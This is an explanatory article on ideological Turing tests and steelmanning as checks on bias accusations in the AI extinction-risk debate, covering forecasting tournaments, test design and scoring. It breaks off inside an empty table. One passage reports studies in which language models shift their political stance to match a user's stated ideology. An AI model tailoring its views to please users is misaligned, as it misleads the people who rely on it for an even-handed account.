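# Ideological Turing tests and steelmanning as checks on bias accusations in the AI risk debate

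## Why each side of the AI risk debate calls the other biased

An ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state an opposing view so that its holders, or other judges, cannot tell the statement from a believer's. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 and named it after Alan Turing's idea that a machine might pass for a person in written conversation. Steelmanning means stating and answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if the opponent did not put it that way. It is the opposite of attacking a straw man, which is a weak version of an argument made to be easy to refute. Both procedures are meant for people who suspect that their opponents are attacking a position nobody holds.

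In the debate over whether AI could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, the concerned group puts a substantial probability on such a catastrophe this century, while the skeptics put a very low one on it. Members of each camp often make bias accusations, claiming that the other camp's beliefs come from motive, group loyalty or faulty thinking rather than from the evidence.

Skeptics about AI catastrophe include both people who think the technology is mostly hype and people who expect it to change society enormously for the better. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) separates the question of whether advanced AI will transform society from the question of whether that transformation will do good or harm.

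### A tournament that changed few minds

The best-known measurement of the gap comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two.

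Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts in private. Experts then joined teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organizers merged the teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash.

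In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which cites The Economist.

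Four months of paid argument changed these numbers little. The gap in percentage points roughly halved from the private first round, when the AI experts put extinction at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%, but the experts' figure stayed around ten times the superforecasters'. Karger's summary was that "persuasion was largely a wash". He was reluctant to read much into the halving because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, and news about AI safety may have changed the estimates of some who stayed.

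The two groups did not disagree about everything, though, and the pattern matters for what came next. These are the median forecasts that Karger gave in the interview, with the more exact superforecaster figure for catastrophe from Digital Watch:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost identical |
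| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |
| Year by which an AI has written three New York Times bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| World economic growth above 15% in some year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |

The groups agree on asteroids, which have a historical record to estimate from, so experts can't simply be giving higher estimates for every kind of catastrophe. The groups differ by a decade or so on how soon AI will become very capable, which is modest over such a span. They disagree widely about what capable AI would do to the economy and the human race, for which there is no historical record.

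### The explanations that followed

When intelligent people with money at stake still disagree after months of discussion, readers start to look for the cause in the people themselves. The first explanation offered was ignorance. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a July 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction" before. He thought a couple of months of back-and-forth, amid a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb the subject. He had the same doubt about some of the AI experts, who for all he knew worked on building robot arms.

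Alexander relied on the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who worried about AI more than most. McCluskey recalled that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent progress as the same hype that had preceded earlier disappointments, and that he never got them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who put causal reasoning into mathematical form, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. This account is evidence that some skeptics did not know parts of the concerned group's case, but it is one participant's memory, and he saw only a small part of the tournament.

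McCluskey's account also counts against his own side. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought the recent advances were hype. When he met them, he was unprepared to explain himself. This is close to the rival explanation that the experts had formed their views among people who already agreed with them. Commenters on an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat. Karger accepts the criticism that the expert sample leaned toward effective altruism.

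The figure shows a social tie but not its cause, since people may go to such meetups because they already worry about AI. The superforecasters were probably self-selected too. Three told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

Other readers explained the disagreement by temperament or by the way people handle numbers. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* guessed that experts willing to spend months on such a project must be unusually open to strange ideas, and that the worried ones would score higher on neuroticism. Fisher and Severini cite a similar view from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the current AI boom and who now warns about AI. He said that mood and disposition divide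 optimists from pessimists, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

One commenter suspected that the experts had anchored on earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%, which the organizers had shown participants. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to the first figure a person saw. The institute's survey of the general public gave this some support. Respondents first put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 2%, but lowered it to one in 30 million after seeing a list of rare events with their true probabilities. When Karger's team removed the smallest probabilities from the list, however, several people just picked the lowest figure on offer, which suggests they had meant "very unlikely" all along. If small percentages carry so little meaning, the superforecasters' 0.38% is as doubtful as the experts' 3%.

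Other accusations are blunter and concern motive. Marc Andreessen, an influential investor in AI, wrote in 2023 that people who fear the technology are either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". By opportunists he meant chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out their competitors. More recently, Vox ran an article by Sigal Samuel headlined *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. It is about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The article is fairer than its headline. Samuel found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", found some of its opponents' arguments compelling too, and concluded that both camps were working from worldviews, with assumptions and values that are hard to see from outside.

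On the concerned side, Alexander explained that he would not defer to the tournament's forecasters because what he heard from them was "the same dumb arguments as all the other people I roll my eyes at". Elsewhere in the essay he rejects the idea that they are stupid, and he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% in response to the tournament. Still, his remark is a judgment on the other side's thinking, and a skeptic will learn little from it about where that thinking went wrong.

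Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, observe that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had been sifting the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when any embarrassing result is far in the future. They add that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Most bias accusations lack this kind of measured error about opponents, but the error concerns only opponents' numbers. Someone may misjudge what probability skeptics will give and still know perfectly well why they give a low one. And people who assume that others think roughly as they do will predict others' forecasts well if their own view is common and badly if it is extreme.

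### Why the accusations stall

The Effective Altruism Forum thread illustrates how such exchanges go. One commenter said that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the dangers. Another answered that anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find a thousand better careers. A third replied, more usefully, that the explanation is too easy to vary. You can "flip the sign" and say that AI developers play down the risk to protect their profits and status, or swap in nuclear war or climate change and run the argument word for word. Because the explanation fits every dispute equally well, it can't be used to determine who is right in this one. The third commenter still allowed that motivated reasoning exists and might explain part of the gap.

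C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, named this move in his 1940s essay "Bulverism". He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute an opponent, and can instead assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected that you have to show that someone is wrong before it makes sense to explain why he made the mistake. The father's claim about triangles is true whatever his motives. Lewis also noticed that either side can use this tactic. If a financial interest discredits the laboratory head who says AI is safe, it also discredits the laboratory head who says it is dangerous, and listeners are no closer to knowing who is right.

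Forecasting track records have not yet shown either camp to be more reliable. Early signs favored the experts. Alexander noted in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reportedly cost $63 million to train, while the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. A companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how much existential risk they saw.

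People are also poor judges of who is biased. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this problem in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In three surveys, people rated themselves less susceptible to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or fellow travelers at an airport. In a follow-up study, the researchers told participants who had rated themselves above average about the bias that produces such ratings. The participants insisted that their own ratings were accurate and objective. In a last study, people took a test and then judged it in ways that flattered their own score. They recognized this bias in a peer but not in themselves.

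A year earlier, Pronin, Justin Kruger, Kenneth Savitsky and Ross had found a related effect, which they called the illusion of asymmetric insight. In most of the six studies in *You Don't Know Me, But I Know You* (2001), people believed they knew their peers better than their peers knew them. This seems to be partly because we treat what others do and say as revealing, but treat our own private thoughts as the only real guide to ourselves. In the sixth study, members of opposing groups each believed that their side understood the other side better than the other side understood theirs.

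They cannot both be right about that. None of these experiments involved AI, and none shows that a particular accusation is false, since a person who is blind to his own bias may still see his opponent's clearly. But the experiments do give both sides reason to be less certain. If a member of the concerned group leaves a conversation sure that the skeptic never grasped the argument, Pronin's work would predict that feeling whether or not the skeptic grasped it. The same applies to a skeptic who leaves feeling sure that the other person didn't understand.

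### Two claims inside one accusation

Much of the confusion comes from conflating two claims. One is that the other side does not know our case. The other is that they know it but weigh it badly, because of a motive or the group they belong to. Alexander's remark about people who had never encountered the arguments is an example of the first, and Andreessen's remark about opportunists is an example of the second. The complaint that the experts talked mostly to each other could be either, since they may never have heard the objections, or may have heard them and dismissed them because nobody they respected took them seriously.

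Both claims may also be false, and the two sides could still disagree just as much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says that the odds after hearing an argument equal the odds before, multiplied by a factor for the argument's strength. Suppose two people agree, after careful thought, that some argument for AI risk should triple the odds of catastrophe. If one started at 10% and the other at 0.1%, they end at 25% and about 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but McCluskey met skeptics who started low because they remembered decades of overstated promises about AI, and technologies such as the internet that had moved economic growth less than people predicted. Someone can start low for these reasons without having a motive to dismiss the risk.

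The first claim is much easier to check than the second. If skeptics don't know the concerned group's case, they should be unable to write it down in a form that its believers would accept as their own, and the same goes for the concerned group and the skeptics' case. An ideological Turing test checks this directly. Steelmanning checks it more loosely, since it is hard to strengthen an argument one has not understood. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023, partly to find out whether the two camps had misunderstood each other. The second claim is harder to check because a person can state a case flawlessly and still have a salary, or a circle of friends, that depends on rejecting it.

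## How an ideological Turing test is run and scored

The ideological Turing test began as a reply to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and columnist. He told an interviewer for Five Books that liberals can explain what conservatives think because "people like me actually do listen", but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. He said someone fiercely opposed to Keynesian economics, the school that favors government spending to fight recessions, could not explain a Keynesian argument even roughly.

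Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, answered Krugman in June 2011 on his blog at Econlib. He left Krugman's opening words, "In my experience with these things", out of his quotation, which made the claim slightly bolder. Caplan thought the opposite asymmetry held, at least among academics. He argued that a leading economics program teaches every student the Keynesian case, but a student can earn a doctorate without knowing how a libertarian differs from a conservative. He admitted that readers could dismiss this as easily as he dismissed Krugman, and proposed a way to settle the question.

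Caplan proposed a test in which he would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on which one isn't really a liberal. Krugman would then join five libertarians with doctorates, and libertarian readers would question them for an hour and vote on which one isn't really a libertarian. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would, but Krugman never accepted.

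With six people in the room, a voter who guesses at random will name the impostor one time in six, and the real liberals will get some votes too. So a natural way to score the test is to say Caplan passes if he gets no more votes than they do.

Caplan said the test should compare people of the same kind, intellectuals with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers, preferably in the same field. He also conceded that the test is an imperfect criterion, "especially for highly idiosyncratic views". Few people have had a reason to learn such views. If a member of the concerned group can't imitate one researcher's private theory of why AI will turn out harmless, they may still understand skeptics in general.

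A commenter on Caplan's post raised the related worry that people with minority views have an advantage because they pick up the majority's views from everyone around them. That might help people who worry about AI, most of whom live among people who don't. But Peter McCluskey admitted that he had nearly forgotten that intelligent skeptics exist, which suggests the advantage can fade.

### What happened when people tried it

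The first attempts were signed blog posts. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, wrote an essay defending liberalism as a liberal would, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, he blamed this partly on readers knowing who he was and being on guard. A commenter at Econlib (2011) had already made the same complaint about signed attempts by Caplan and fellow economist Brad DeLong.

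Somin found other causes in his own writing. He had avoided the aggressive rhetoric typical of true believers and had picked issues where he found the left's case strongest. His imaginary liberal also shared his sympathy for mainstream economics, which many liberals lack. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* (2011), thought Somin had done reasonably well, but that his liberal sometimes seemed more interested in disputing libertarianism than in making a positive case for liberalism.

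Leah Libresco, then an atheist who blogged about religion, ran the first version with hidden authors and many judges, the people who rate statements or guess which are genuine. In 2011, fifteen people, some Christian and some atheist, answered four questions as atheists and four as Christians. Each produced a genuine statement, which gives a view the writer holds, and an impostor statement, in which the writer tries to pass as a believer in a view they reject. Readers placed each entry on a four-point scale from atheist to Christian.

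Libresco published the share of judges who found each entry convincing, with the results for the second round in *Christian Round Winners*. Averaging those shares, and leaving out one participant who identified as both atheist and Christian, gives this picture:

| Round and judges | Genuine entries taken as real | Impostor entries taken as real |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist round, atheist judges | 56% | 62% |
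| Christian round, Christian judges | 59% | 49% |
| Christian round, atheist judges | 53% | 55% |

In the atheist round, the Christians' answers were slightly more convincing than the atheists' own. Christians wrote the top three entries, one of which persuaded 94% of the atheist judges. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco attributes this result to her questions being dull and the answers easy to guess. The judges also relied on poor clues. For example, one Catholic did very well after mentioning a webcomic that many atheists assumed no Christian would enjoy.

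She wrote stranger questions the next year, and some of the atheists began accusing each other of being fakes. Three real Christians led the 2012 Christian round with scores of 85% to 88%, according to *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), while the best two impostors scored 68% and 60%. The writers and judges had also changed, so the new questions may not be the reason for the improvement. It didn't last, and in *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013), two Catholics finished ahead of all five real atheists.

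John Roccia went further and hid that there was a test. He wrote for Open Borders, a site that argues for free migration. In July 2013 he posted an essay there under the name "Land of the Free", arguing that mass immigration would damage American politics. He defended it against his allies in the comments for about a week before admitting it was a test. One colleague knew and argued against him to help hide it. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, linked to the essay as a real example of the argument.

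Roccia gave himself only a C+ for posing as a restrictionist. His judges all supported open borders, and nobody who wanted to restrict immigration had turned up to agree with him. One reader said afterwards that he had wondered whether it was an ideological Turing test, because he found it odd that a restrictionist would be so patient and never make the usual attacks. Somin's portrayal of a liberal had also been too polite.

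### Live questions or a written text

Caplan wanted live questioning, but nearly everyone who has run a test since has used written answers. Live questions are harder to prepare for and let judges follow up on a weak answer, but they also test things besides understanding. In a later post at Econlib (2011), Caplan listed the questions most likely to expose him, including ones about the news, which he didn't follow, and ones that called for a political mood he had never felt. He also expected that, when asked for arguments, he would get carried away and argue for things that real liberals take for granted.

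A commenter objected that this was "mission creep", because the point had been to find out whether people can state their opponents' beliefs, which they can do without sharing their opponents' interests or feelings. The objection seems right for the dispute about AI. Asking which conferences a person attends will catch outsiders, even if they know the case well. A judge is more likely to catch people who don't know the case by asking what evidence would lower their estimate of the risk, and then asking why.

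Written statements take less work than live conversation, and every judge sees the same text. Libresco still hoped to replace her essays with chat logs. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) used both formats in an experiment with 203 people, who either debated or wrote, for their own side or the opposite one. However, the researchers aimed to reduce hostility, not to score understanding.

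### How much the judges know

Somin's readers knew who the author was, and Roccia's didn't know there was anything to find out. Libresco instead uses what most researchers would now call blind judging, in which the judges know that some statements are fake, but not who wrote which or what the writer believes.

Blind judging removes Somin's problem but creates a smaller one, because judges who know about the impostors look for them, and genuine writers may adapt their answers. A commenter on Libresco's article recalled a liberal Christian whose honest answers did badly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. If real Christians learn from this to write what a typical Christian would write, impostors only have to match those typical answers, which is easier than matching the answers real Christians would otherwise give. The commenter suggested collecting some genuine statements from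 people who have never heard of the test and checking whether they do better or worse than those written for it.

Roccia's complete concealment avoids the problem, but it requires lying to people. He later apologized to the Cato analyst, who had cited an invented opponent in good faith.

### Who judges

In Caplan's version of the test, the judges are believers in the view being imitated. *Ideological Turing Tests*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, instead has "outside observers" try to tell the impostor from a believer, though it also quotes Caplan's version. The choice of judges can change the result. In Libresco's 2011 Christian round, Christian judges put the real Christians ten points ahead of the impostors on average, while atheist judges put the impostors two points ahead. Roccia's guess at the reason was that a Republican who wants other Republicans to take him for a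 Democrat only needs to act out their stereotype of one.

Libresco let people from both camps vote, but counted only the imitated group's votes when naming winners. A test on AI risk should do the same. If a skeptic posing as someone worried about AI risk talks about robots rising up in hatred of their makers, other skeptics might find it authentic, but people who work on the subject would probably spot the imitation quickly.

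The believers who judge a test don't all hold the same views, however. Two sincere Christians scored only 35% and 21% in 2012, and Libresco wondered whether her Christian readers were too conservative to recognize them. Skeptics about AI risk are at least as mixed. Someone who thinks the technology is mostly hype could easily reject a sincere statement by someone who expects powerful AI to go well. Somin advised specifying more exactly what kind of opponent the writer should imitate, and the judges should be of that kind too.

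Organizers also have to decide how many statements each judge reads. In 2011 Libresco put all the entries in one long survey, which discouraged people from finishing but let her compute each judge's accuracy. In 2012 she gave each entry its own survey, and reported in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) that responses dropped steeply as readers tired. Entries near the end had fewer judges, who were perhaps unusually dedicated. Randomizing the order for each judge would have helped, but she lacked the software.

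### Guessing the author or agreeing with the statement

Most tests ask judges whether a statement is real or fake, but an older experiment asked them whether they agreed with it. As Caplan recounts at Econlib, Robyn Dawes and two colleagues recruited students in 1972 who supported or opposed the Vietnam War, and had them write statements that a typical "hawk" and a typical "dove" on campus would endorse. Other hawks then judged the hawk statements, some of which doves had written, and other doves judged the dove statements, some of which hawks had written.

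Whether judges agree with a statement is closer to what a bias accusation is about than whether they guess that its writer holds the view. Scoring by guesses favors writers who know the group's slang and penalizes accurate statements written in the wrong tone. Scoring by agreement depends less on tone, but it can reward saying very little. Nearly everyone on both sides could accept that AI "brings serious risks as well as benefits", so a writer who said only that would not have shown any understanding of the other side. Asking judges both whether they agree and whether the statement includes the main reasons for the view would partly address these problems.

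### What counts as passing

An impostor's score can't be interpreted without a baseline, which is how genuine entries score with the same judges. Libresco at first used a fixed cutoff. Judges rated entries from zero (atheist) to three (Christian), and an entry in the Christian round had to average above two to pass. Christian judges passed only two entries, one of which was Libresco's own impostor entry, so seven of the eight real Christians failed.

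Whether an entry passes a fixed cutoff also depends on how suspicious the judges are. In 2013, a majority of atheist judges approved only six of the eleven entries in their round, while a majority of Christian judges approved all but three in theirs. An impostor approved by 45% of the atheists might be doing as well as one approved by 55% of the Christians. Caplan's bet has the same problem, since he and Krugman would have faced different voters.

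The genuine writers should resemble the impostors in everything but belief. If the real skeptics are professors and the impostors are undergraduates, judges may only be telling professors from undergraduates. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* handled this well. It randomly assigned partisans to write 100 words as a Democrat or as a Republican, so the keenest believers and the best mimics could not choose their role.

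### Scoring

Psychologists have a standard way to separate a judge's ability to tell two things apart from the judge's habit of giving one answer more than the other. It comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well observers pick out a faint signal from noise. Let H be the share of genuine statements that the judge calls real, and F the share of impostor statements that the judge calls real. Then

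d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. d′ measures how well the judge tells genuine statements from impostor ones. It is zero when the judge calls both kinds real equally often, positive when the judge calls genuine statements real more often, and negative when the judge calls impostor statements real more often. c measures the judge's overall tendency to call statements real or fake. With this formula, it is negative for a judge who leans toward "real" and positive for one who leans toward "fake". Some papers reverse the sign of c, so its meaning depends on the definition used.

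Suppose ten people who fear an AI catastrophe each write a statement explaining why, and ten skeptics each write one pretending to share that fear. A judge from the concerned group reads all twenty without names. She calls eight of the genuine statements and seven of the impostor statements real, so she classifies 11 of the 20 correctly (8 + 3), or 55%. Since z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.7) about 0.52, her sensitivity (d′) is about 0.32 and her response bias (c) about −0.68. She can barely tell the groups apart, if at all, and she tends to judge statements genuine.

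A more suspicious judge might call three of the genuine statements real and two of the impostor statements. He has the same accuracy (55%) and d′ (0.32) as the first judge, but his c is +0.68. The first judge let 70% of the skeptics pass as believers, while the second caught 80% of them. Although the two judges are equally good at the task, someone who wanted to prove that skeptics don't understand the argument could quote the 80%, and someone who wanted to prove that they do could quote the 70%.

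Twenty statements are also far too few. The gap between H and F is 10 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of the error from chance alone, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.19

or about 19 points. A rough 95% range for the true gap runs from −28 to +48 points, so this sample cannot show that the judge detected impostors. It can't show that she failed to, either. For a 10-point gap to reach two standard errors, the test would need about 150 statements of each kind, and for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size it would need about 290.

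Small tests are too easy to pass if passing only requires that judges did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin. Almost any impostor can pass a test with one judge and twenty statements. It would be fairer to fix in advance the largest gap between the judges' accuracy and chance that still counts as a pass, and collect enough statements to rule out a larger one.

Adding judges doesn't make up for a shortage of writers. More than 1,100 atheists voted in Libresco's first round, enough to establish how convincing each of the fifteen entries was. But only eight Christians wrote as impostors, and another eight might have done much worse. Putting her averages for that round into the formula gives a d′ of about −0.13, compared with +0.23 for Christian judges in the Christian round. Both figures are rough because they pool different entries and judges, and with so few writers, neither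 is good evidence about Christians or atheists in general.

A clearly negative d′ is still worth explaining, because it means the judges noticed a real difference but misread it. *The Judges Lose The Ritual Round of the ITT* describes a 2015 round in which Christians posed as non-Christians and the three impostor answers took the top three places. Libresco remarked that the judges had separated the two groups very well but had mistaken each for the other.

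It helps to ask judges how sure they are and why. Caplan voted in Libresco's 2011 test and wrote at Econlib (2011) that he wouldn't claim more than 80% certainty about any answer. He had taken references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussions of the problem of evil as a sign of a Christian posing as one, because he rarely heard atheists dwell on it. A simple vote of real or fake leaves out the judge's confidence and reasons. Impostors could also learn from reasons like Caplan's what they had misunderstood.

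### Language models as impostors

Libresco could assume that her contestants had written their own answers. Today, a contestant in an unsupervised written test can ask a chatbot to write as a worried AI researcher or a skeptic and paste in the result. The judges then learn what the chatbot can produce, but not whether the contestant understands the other side.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested language models as stand-ins for people who judged the accuracy of political headlines. People rated headlines that suited their own side as more accurate. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap and Google's Gemma 36%, while Meta's Llama showed no sensitivity to political alignment. So the quality of an imitation depends a great deal on the model, and a contestant who uses one can choose a model that imitates well.

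Models also adjust to the person they are talking to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology predicted a model's stance better than any other biographical detail, including race, gender, age and education. Just replacing one side's preferred terms with the other's reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched comparisons for models with publicly available weights and 4.2% for three closed models. These results suggest that a contestant may get a sympathetic account of a view from a model without knowing much about what to ask for, although agreeing with a user is different from posing as a partisan.

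Judges can't rely on being able to spot text written by a model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) cites a study of thirteen models writing election disinformation, in which people could tell AI text from human text only 42% of the time. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), comments that an automated detector marked as model-assisted were longer, used more passive verbs and had more predictable wording. These traits may partly reflect what the detector looks for, and a contestant can edit them out. None of these studies asked believers to tell a model's statement of their view from one by a fellow believer, so they don't prove that models pass an ideological Turing test.

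Genuine believers can also cheat, which is easier to overlook. If they and the impostors use the same chatbot, their statements will become similar, H and F will be nearly equal, and the two sides will appear to understand each other very well even if they don't understand each other at all.

Live questioning offers some protection because judges can follow up on answers that sound hollow. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which put models through live conversations with human interrogators, describes the format as "flexible, interactive, and adversarial". But as the title says, models can pass such a test, so typed conversation alone won't keep them out when a contestant can relay the questions to one. It is safest to have contestants write in a supervised room without a chatbot or answer questions aloud.

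### The test as a standard for AI models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) names the ideological Turing test as a standard for the company's AI model, Claude. When a user asks for the case for a political view, Claude should present it in terms that people who hold the view would accept as their own. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had written this standard into Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

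The evaluation that Anthropic published alongside this standard instead measures whether a model answers opposing political sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering the same subject from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader. Anthropic checked a subsample with GPT-5, whose grades for even-handedness agreed with Claude's 92% of the time.

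A model can treat both sides equally without describing either in a way its believers would recognize. It could do well on the paired requests by giving equally long and equally well-sourced caricatures of both sides, though neither side would accept its account. To test whether Claude meets the standard that Anthropic set, someone would have to mix its statements with statements by real partisans and show them to judges who hold each view, without telling the judges which statements are Claude's.

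## What experiments found when people posed as their opponents

Researchers have asked people to pose as their opponents on the Vietnam War, American health care, party politics, Brexit, Covid vaccines and veganism. None of the five main studies concerns AI, but they give some idea of how well people know the other side's case. The results depend heavily on how the researchers tested this.

### Whether judges can spot the impostors

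In the 1972 experiment by Robyn Dawes and two colleagues, students accepted or rejected statements written to express their own side's views on Vietnam. Caplan gives the counts on EconLog (2013), quoting the psychologist Clark McCauley. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements by doves, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements by hawks and 8 of the 40 by fellow doves.

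Hawks rejected 40% of the doves' attempts to pose as hawks, but they also rejected more than a quarter of their own side's statements, so the 40% alone doesn't show that doves had little idea what hawks thought. The gap is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10.5. McCauley calls the doves' exaggeration significant, perhaps because the original analysis used more than these totals, but the totals alone don't establish it. The totals are also too small to show that hawks understood doves better than doves understood hawks, although one of Caplan's commenters read them that way.

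Dawes and his colleagues considered two explanations for the exaggeration. People may find signs of moderation in an opponent harder to take in, and so forget them. Or they may exaggerate because an extreme position is easier to dismiss, which is the kind of motive people allege when they accuse opponents of bias. Another commenter suggested that the doves may have described some hawks accurately, because the people doves think of as hawks may be more extreme than the people who call themselves hawks.

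Fifty years later, Mike Yeomans found the opposite error. For *The straw man effect* (2022), he recruited people on both sides of the debate over Obamacare, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance in the United States. He asked them to describe the most common arguments for and against it and gave them an incentive to do it well. They had limited success at imitating their opponents, and their versions were generally milder than the genuine arguments. Somin and Roccia had made the same mistake when they posed as their opponents and wrote too politely. Yeomans's participants also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. He used language-processing algorithms as a benchmark for their performance.

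The most optimistic result comes from *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. In 2019 they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican, but a random half had to pose as a member of the party they opposed. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most of their readers. Another 746 partisans then each read 16 genuine and fake statements from both parties, and could earn up to $4 for correctly guessing which were genuine.

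Readers did no better than chance at telling members of their own party from impostors. They made almost 12,000 guesses on about 900 statements, so a small sample can't explain the result. Readers also rated the impostors as identifying with the party just as strongly as the real members did. So these impostors were neither too extreme, like the doves who posed as hawks, nor too mild, like the participants in Yeomans's study.

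Readers called too many statements real. Democrats were more suspicious of any statement that claimed to come from a Republican, genuine or not, while Republicans trusted statements about equally regardless of the claimed party or whether they were genuine. Readers' confidence didn't indicate their accuracy, because they felt surest when they thought a statement was real, whether or not it was.

Readers were no better at judging statements from their own party than statements from the other one, though a Republican, for example, has presumably met many Republicans and should have some advantage in recognizing them. A hundred words about why someone belongs to a party may contain little that distinguishes real members from impostors. The impostors may have understood their opponents very well, or the task may have been too easy to show whether they did.

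Nichols then checked whether the fake and genuine statements differed detectably. Several statistical methods did no better than the human readers, but a lasso regression, which picks out the features of a text that best predict the answer, was right about 70% of the time. Adding BERT, an early language model from Google, raised the accuracy further. So the fakes did differ from the genuine statements, but nobody knows whether the difference lay in the arguments or the wording. GPT-4, which the researchers tried on 48 statements in May 2024, accepted statements as genuine even more often than the human readers did.

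### What a pass rate means without a baseline

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked judges whether they agreed with an argument, not who they thought had written it. The researchers recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 on each side of three disputes. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer, then three that someone on the other side might. The judges were another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, who rated these reasons on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten judges from each side rated each argument without knowing what its writer believed.

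Brand and her colleagues set two standards for passing before they collected the data. Under the absolute criterion, an impostor's argument passes if someone who genuinely holds the view answers "agree" or "strongly agree", the top two points on the scale. Under the relative criterion, it passes if a believer rates it at least as high as the average rating believers gave to arguments from their own side, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

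The table gives both pass rates and the average ratings they are based on. All the ratings come from people who hold the view that the impostors were imitating.

| Impostors | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of impostor arguments | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
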